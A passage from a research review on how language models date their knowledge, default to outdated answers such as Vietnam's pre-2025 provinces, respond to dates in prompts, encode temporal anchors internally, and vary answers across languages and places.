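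### Why default answers lag behind the cutoff

Most developers state a single knowledge cutoff for the whole model instead of dating their training text in this way. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that this date can be misleading and introduced the effective cutoff. For a given source, this is the date of the version that the model predicts best.

One study measured the perplexity of several language models on monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better. For Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, it was lowest on versions from around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. For RedPajama, it was lowest on versions from 2019, although its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

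Cheng and colleagues found that new crawls of the web contain a lot of old text, and that the programs that remove duplicates miss slightly different versions of the same article. As a result, many outdated copies remain in the corpus alongside the latest one.

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, found a similar lag in models' answers. They wrote 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. When the questions gave no date, Llama 2's answers most closely matched the correct answers for 2019, although its training text ran to September 2022.

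Dhingra and colleagues had expected a bias toward recent years instead, because the web contains more recent documents than old ones. But people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so text about the last year before a cutoff has had little time to accumulate. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports a related pattern on French trivia, where models did best on historical and timeless questions and worse on those about the 2000s to 2020s. The recent questions are also more often about popular culture and news, on which models do poorly anyway.

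Zhao and colleagues then finetuned Llama 2 to answer as of 2022, without mentioning any year in the questions. They chose 5,000 training questions for which the model had already produced something close to the right answer in one of ten attempts. On test questions from other Wikipedia pages, its score for 2022 rose by up to 62% relative to the original model. Finetuning it to answer as of 2010 raised the score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original.

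The training questions did not contain the test answers, so the model must already have stored much of what it needed. Finetuning mainly changed which period it answered from. Another version was trained to state the year of its latest knowledge before each answer.

### A newer fact that models store but do not use

Vietnam's administrative reform shows how strongly models can default to outdated information. On 1 July 2025, the country reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished all 696 districts. Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on this change and found that at least 20 had information about the reform.

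They asked these models which province an old address is in. Fourteen of the 20 named the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers and the old province alone in 14% to 100%, depending on the model. Adding a date after the reform to the question, without mentioning the reform, raised the share of correct answers to as much as 100%. The models that recovered had both the newer claim and its date in their weights, but a question without a date did not elicit them.

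The mixture formula from the beginning of this report predicts such a default. Most texts that contain an old address were written before the reform, so the address is evidence of an older source. But a user who asks for the province probably wants the current one.

A date could also change a model's answer even when the fact has not changed. To check for this, researchers need questions about facts that stayed the same. Phan and Nguyen's benchmark includes places where the reform left the province, the local unit or both unaffected, which makes it possible to separate outdated answers from other mistakes.

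*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on changes of officeholder, counting only cases where the model gave the newer name when asked another way. According to Phan and Nguyen's summary, the older name was still more probable in 4.1% to 10.3% of these cases. Starting the prompt with a date restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of these errors.

This default is much rarer than the one for Vietnamese addresses. The changes of officeholder happened between 2010 and 2024, so the likely reason is that people had more time to write about many of them before the models were trained. The two studies also measured different things, since one compared probabilities and the other scored written answers.

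Whether a model gives the current answer also depends on the form of the question. Phan and Nguyen describe a 2025 benchmark, evolveQA, on which models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when answering in their own words. Choosing from a list that includes the newer answer tests recognition more than recall.

Even when a model has stored dates, they may be imprecise. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models prefer statements that pair a fact with a correct date over those with a wrong date. It found that the models were not very robust and made errors that a person would not make. Getting one well-chosen date right therefore doesn't show that a model knows when a claim became true or stopped being true.

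### Telling a model what year it is

Many developers put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such a date changes a model's behaviour. The study asked the model directly for the current year. It also varied the year in prompts such as "In 1960 there" and checked the tense of the next verb. The year implied by the model's grammar is the first for which "is" or "will" is more probable than "was".

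In 13 pretrained-only models, this grammatical year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for estimates from Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method. The same weights can therefore reflect different dates in different kinds of text. For OLMo-7B, whose training text ended in early 2023, the verb test gives a date of 2022 and the Wikipedia test gives early 2020.

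After finetuning, the models answered the direct question consistently. A one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had given years that varied widely with the question's wording, but after finetuning it answered 2023 every time. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted all the years in the finetuning data by a fixed amount, the year in the answer shifted by about the same amount.

They then trained the small OLMo 2 model with the year in its system prompt and tested it on all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. It stated the given year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. When the prompt gave the year as 1988, for example, the model answered "1988" but still used the past tense for years up to about 2021. Larger models also showed a mismatch between the stated year and the tenses. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the given year, but its tenses matched in only 53.3%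 of cases.

Factual recall differs from verb tense, but the Vietnamese results suggest that it can be similarly resistant. In a follow-up test with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt. With written reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time. When the date was in the question and the models reasoned first, seven of eight never gave only the old province.

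These two conditions differ in reasoning as well as in the position of the date. But for most models, putting the date in the question also reduced outdated answers more than putting it in the system prompt. Each figure comes from a single run, and Phan and Nguyen designed this comparison after seeing their earlier results.

A date doesn't help if the model doesn't recognise that the answer depends on it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that models with web search can also miss this. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and reports that models do worse when the need for recent information depends on the context.

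### How a year selects an answer

Researchers can use facts with known dates to test whether a network links conflicting answers to the conditions under which each is true. The biographies of Niels Cavalli don't allow this test because they are undated.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for attention heads that matter for dated facts but not for timeless ones. They found one or two such heads in each of three models and set their output to zero. These are the average scores before and after, in per cent:

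| Model | Dated facts, before | Dated facts, after | Timeless facts, before | Timeless facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 29.7 | 25.6 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 22.4 | 19.8 | 62.7 | 62.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 | 26.0 | 59.8 | 60.6 |

Without these heads, Llama often ranked an answer from another year higher, such as a different South Korean president. The heads also responded to indirect dates, such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they do not depend on digits alone. But Llama kept most of its ability to recall dated facts without them, so other parts of the network must contribute.

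In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) traced these contributions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using TempLAMA prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They kept only facts for which a model answered correctly for at least two years that had different answers, which showed that the model had stored those answers.

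The year affects the answer by two routes:

- In the early and middle layers, the tokens of the person's name take in information about the year. The hidden state for "Ronaldo" then favours the team he played for at that time.
- From the middle layers onward, the last token of the prompt takes in the year directly. Later feed-forward layers turn this information into a preference for one team.

To test the route through the name, Niwa and colleagues copied the name's hidden state from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another. This made the first year's answer more probable and the second year's less probable, with little effect on answers from other years. A general "2010" signal, estimated from prompts about other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the information is specific to that person at that time.

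To test the direct route, they transferred only the information that the last token takes in from the year. This recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the two years' answers, almost all of it through the feed-forward layers. The effects of the two routes are roughly additive. The name route mattered more for facts about political office, and the direct route mattered more for facts about sports teams.

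This is strong evidence that the models retained several claims along with their conditions. It doesn't show how often they do so, because the experiments included only facts for which the year produced the right answers. The prompts were also all in English and began with a year. These models process text from left to right, so the representation of a name can't include information from a date that comes after it. The models therefore can't use the name route in the same way when a question ends with the year.

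### Can hidden states reveal an outdated fact?

A model might also represent that a claim it learned is likely to be out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's training, using 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. The probes scored 0.83 to 0.95 in six models on facts they had not been trained on (chance is 0.5). Methods based on the model's uncertainty scored close to chance, so a model can appear as confident in an outdated answer as in a current one.

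A model cannot have read about a change that happened after its training text ended, so the probe must rely on something else, such as how often that kind of fact changes. Coaches, for instance, lose their jobs more often than companies change owners.

Elbadry and colleagues also gave identical questions to models with different training cutoffs. The probe's score was nearly always higher for the model trained before the change, and since the questions were identical, the type of fact cannot explain the difference. But the later model had also been trained on more text about that period, and the probe may be responding to that. The probe could still be useful for deciding when to search the web, even if it detects only a risk that the fact has changed.

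### Legitimate variation across places and languages

Answers can differ between languages without being inconsistent. If someone asks in German how old you must be to buy beer, 16 is a reasonable answer, because that is the rule in Germany. If the question is in English, a model may answer 21, the age in the United States. The language gives some evidence of where the user lives, though English gives much less than German does.

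To distinguish such variation from inconsistency, a researcher can repeat the question with the condition, such as the country, stated. For example, "At what age can people buy beer in Germany?" has the same correct answer in every language. The researcher should also keep the language fixed and change the country. The answer should change for the United States but stay the same for Belgium, where the age is also 16. Including Belgium catches models that give a different number whenever the question names a different country.

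| Answers to the plain question | Answers with the condition stated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Differ between languages | Correct and the same in every language | The model stored the condition and assumed a different one in each language |
| Differ between languages | Still differ between languages | The model is inconsistent, perhaps because it learned different claims from texts in each language |
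| Agree between languages | Do not change when the country changes, though they should | The model lost the condition or never learned the other answers |

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced BorderLines, an early dataset of 726 questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories. The paper found that models tend to report geopolitical facts differently depending on the language of the question, and called this tendency geopolitical bias.

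Suppose a model says the Falkland Islands belong to Britain when asked in English and to Argentina when asked in Spanish. Different answers about the legal age for buying beer can both be right because the law varies by country, but the language of a question doesn't change whose claim to the islands is true. A good answer in either language would say that Britain governs the islands and Argentina claims them.

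The missing condition is who makes the claim. If a question begins "According to the Argentine government", the answer should be Argentina in both languages. If the model gives that answer, it has linked the claim to its holder, and the same question without that phrase only brought up the view most common in the language used. Otherwise, the model may have linked the claim to the language alone.

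BorderLines concludes that multilingual models store and recall facts differently from multilingual people, who are more likely to reconcile what they read in different languages. But different answers in different languages do not show that a model keeps a separate store for each language. A model with a single store would show the same pattern if it used the language as a cue to the likely author. The place name is another cue, since Spanish speakers call the Falkland Islands the Malvinas. Asking about "the Malvinas" in English would help to separate the effect of the name from that of the language.

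Laws usually depend on both place and time, so stating only one may not be enough. Phan and Nguyen cite a test of Vietnamese law, VLegal-Bench, in which models chose outdated legislation over laws from 2024 and 2025, even though the country was clear. A fuller test would ask about the same rule in two countries, before and after one of them changed it. A model that tracked both place and time would change its answer only for that country, and only for dates after the change.
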